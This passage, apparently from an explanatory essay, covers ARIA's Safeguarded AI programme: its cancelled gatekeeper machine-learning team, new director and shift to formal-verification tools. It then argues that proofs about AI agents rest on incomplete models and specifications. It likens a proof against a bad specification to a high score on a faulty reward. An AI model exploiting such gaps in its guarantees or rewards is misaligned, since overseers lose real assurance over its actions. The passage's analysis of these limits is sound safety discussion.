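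ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. It had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's director had come to think they would probably choose none of the applicants, because ordinary progress in AI now seemed likely to provide many of the needed abilities soon. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists that part of the programme as cancelled. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann describes moving £18 million from machine learning to tools, and considers a consensus around the gatekeeper approach less likely than before.

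Nora Ammann has also replaced David Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme will turn its tools for writing models and checking proofs into open infrastructure and move towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA accepts proposals continuously and reviews them each quarter, but expects to fund only a few. ARIA said it changed the programme because AI was improving faster than it had expected, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees are impossible. But the general gatekeeper no longer has the team that was supposed to build it.

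The strongest objection to relying on proofs is that a proof applies to the model, not the real system, and the grid record strongly supports this objection. A correct proof based on the incomplete plant models at Odessa would have given a false guarantee about the real plants. Grids are also relatively easy to model, with known equations and a century of measurements. If engineers still get important settings wrong there, a reliable mathematical model of an office or a market seems much further away.

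Supporters of guarantees can answer that a model may include a range of uncertainty, as a safety layer with a margin does, and that the proof must then hold for the whole range. This works only for errors that someone has thought of. It wouldn't have helped at Odessa unless somebody had suspected the plants might disconnect.

A proof that an agent meets a badly written specification is also as misleading as a high score on a faulty reward. The specification for voltage is one line, but nobody has agreed on one for "do no serious harm to the customer." Scale is another problem, since verifying a voltage filter in advance was already impractical on a 140-node grid. Better AI may well make proofs easier to find, which was ARIA's reason for changing course, but it will do less to resolve the disagreement over what to prove.

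Guarantees look most promising for software and chip designs, which can be modeled almost exactly because they are already written in formal languages. ARIA's new focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics fits this well. AI agents could benefit indirectly. For example, engineers might prove that the program enforcing an agent's permissions never lets it write outside one folder, whatever the language model outputs. The proof would not cover whether the files inside that folder are correct.
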